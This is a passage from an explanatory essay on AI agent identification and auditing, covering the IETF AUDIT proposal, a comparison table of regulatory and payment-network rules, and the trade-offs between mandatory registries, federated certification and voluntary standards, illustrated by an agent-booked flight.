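The May version of IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) is meant to let an auditor reconstruct the full chain from the user's intent to the final action. Of these projects, it comes closest to what the traveller needs, because it could show where in the chain "cheap" disappeared.

On 6 July, the IETF declined the request for a session, according to the document history of Kühlewind's proposal, which records no reason. The proposal listed six existing groups with overlapping technology. Later that month, the IETF held a session in Vienna to form a working group on how agents communicate. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe the shows of hands there as non-binding, because participants still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list.

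AUDIT got its session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda allotted 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the charter, which would define the group's task. The chairs excluded presentations of particular solutions. Speakers covered the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and three uses: an ordinary user's agent, a company's cloud systems, and conversations in audio and text.

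The session was due to end with questions to the room and next steps, but the agenda was written beforehand and doesn't record the answers. A session like this can't create a working group, because the IETF's steering group has to approve a charter first. The working group would then have to write and agree on the standards, which usually takes years. There is no AUDIT standard yet for an airline or agency to comply with.

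### Comparing the rules

The table compares the main rules and proposals. "None" in the refusal column means that no one is required to refuse a request that lacks identification, though a company may still choose to.

| Rule or proposal | What it identifies | Limits or links identities | Carries the origin onward | Duty to refuse | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's August post | The agent, tied to the user or system that operates it | Links them | Recommends emerging standards | None | Who operates the agent |
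| Reid and colleagues' three settings | A party answerable for each agent | Possible where somebody governs the agents | Depends on the setting | None | Depends on the setting |
| Singapore's framework | The agent and whoever is responsible for it | Links them | Within one organisation | None | Whom the agent acts for |
| EU AI Act, logs | Events in one high-risk system | No | No | None | Whatever the log contains |
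| EU and California disclosure rules | That the other party is software | No | No | None | Nothing |
| China's content labels | The service that produced a file | No | No | None; platforms add a warning | Nothing |
| Web Bot Auth | A domain's key | No | No | None; the website decides | Little, unless each user has a key |
| Visa and Mastercard | An approved agent and a card | Links purchases to a cardholder | As far as the seller | Set by each network's terms | Payment and customer details |
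| Google's payment protocol | The user's signed instructions | No | As far as the seller | Set by the parties' terms | What the user wants to buy |
| AUDIT | The user, the agents and each handover | Could link them | Yes | None | Potentially the whole chain, to an auditor |

The laws in the table are binding but don't provide for tracking a request as it passes between companies. AUDIT would, but it is still a proposal. The payment schemes check identity and offer a practical way to refuse, so they are the most likely to soon change how companies treat agents. They also protect the final node, where a mistake costs the most. But their rules are private contracts that the networks can change, and the networks have more reason to prevent disputed payments than to find out which of several agents misread a request.

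### One registry, several or none

Some companies want much stricter rules. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, recommends that a verified person or organisation sponsor every deployed agent. SpruceID, another identity company, wants each working agent to have a unique identifier and a delegation chain that leads back to a responsible legal person. It would keep the agent's identity stable but limit its permissions by task and time. Both companies would gain business from such rules, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

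**A mandatory registry** would be the most direct way to impose this. Since agents can appear and vanish within seconds, the registry would work best as a list of operators, each of which would answer for its own agents. The argument for it goes as follows:

1. Anyone can create digital identities at almost no cost, so only an outside check can limit how many one party holds.
2. A check works best if everyone uses the same one. Otherwise an operator that loses its registration can get another elsewhere.
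3. Companies have no reason to register if unregistered competitors can do the same business more cheaply, so registration has to be compulsory.

A single list would also make it simple to refuse an agency. The airline could check whether the agency was on the list, and a regulator could tell every airline to stop dealing with an offender, as American regulators do with telephone companies.

The strongest objection to a registry is the power it gives the authority that runs it. A telephone company that loses its registration loses a business, but people increasingly use agents for ordinary tasks, and anyone can run one on a home computer. If individuals have to register, the authority learns who uses agents and can stop a person from using one, but if they are exempt, a fraudster can claim the exemption. A registry could require individuals to register only for risky actions, but for the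 riskiest of these, large payments, banks already check their customers, so the registry would add little.

A national registry would also have to decide how to treat foreign agents. If it accepted them without checks, fraudsters would operate from abroad, but if it rejected them, a traveller's agent might be unable to book with a foreign airline.

In **federated schemes**, several organisations certify operators under common rules and accept one another's certificates, so no single body has to certify every operator. GLEIF's codes work roughly like this, since accredited issuers around the world assign them under shared rules.

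A federation can be much simpler than separate contracts. If 1,000 companies each made an agreement with every other, they would need 499,500 agreements. With a common set of rules, each company has to join only once. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, says that when one organisation's agent contacts another organisation, the two usually have no prior agreement that covers the interaction. The receiving organisation has to evaluate permissions from an issuer it has not chosen to trust.

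A federation's main weakness is that its least careful member can undermine it. Suppose a fraudster's false papers have a 5% chance of getting past each of 20 certifiers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts them is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Everyone else then has to treat the certificate as genuine. Even if every certifier is careful, a company that gets one certificate from each can appear as 20 companies unless the certifiers compare their records.

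The federation can reduce both problems by auditing certifiers, making them pay for losses from false certificates, and checking new applications against a common list. But the more it does this, the more it resembles the single registry it was meant to replace. A reasonable compromise is for certifiers to share only the information needed to detect duplicate companies and to keep customer details to themselves.

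**Voluntary standards** let companies experiment while engineers are still deciding what agent protocols should cover. The case for them is fairly strong at the moment, because a law that required today's formats might preserve their mistakes. For example, a standard that records only a straight chain would be a poor legal requirement if agents usually combine the work of several others. Companies also have some reason to join without a law. A seller that accepts Visa's agents can win the customers who use them, and an agency that keeps good records can defend itself in a dispute.

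The parties that most need identifying have the least reason to take part. A fraudster can skip the signatures and logs that a careful agency pays for, and loses nothing unless somebody refuses its requests. Even an honest agency has less reason to join because much of the benefit goes to other companies. Internet providers have the same poor incentives to filter forged addresses, and some took most of a decade to do so.

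Making an agency pay for every booking whose source it can't name could correct this without a law dictating the format. The agency could use whichever of Web Bot Auth, co-signed handovers or ordinary contracts worked best. While the standards are unsettled, this approach seems preferable for most purchases, and federated certificates seem preferable for operators that want to handle costly or irreversible actions. But this liability can't cover an anonymous operator on an open network without a deposit.

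In the flight example, either a registry or a federation would confirm that the booking agency is a real company, which the traveller probably knew already from dealing with it. Either scheme would be more useful if the business-class fare had come from a supplier that had since closed its website, because the traveller or the agency could find out who owned it. To show who dropped the word "cheap", they would still need the requests that passed between the agents.
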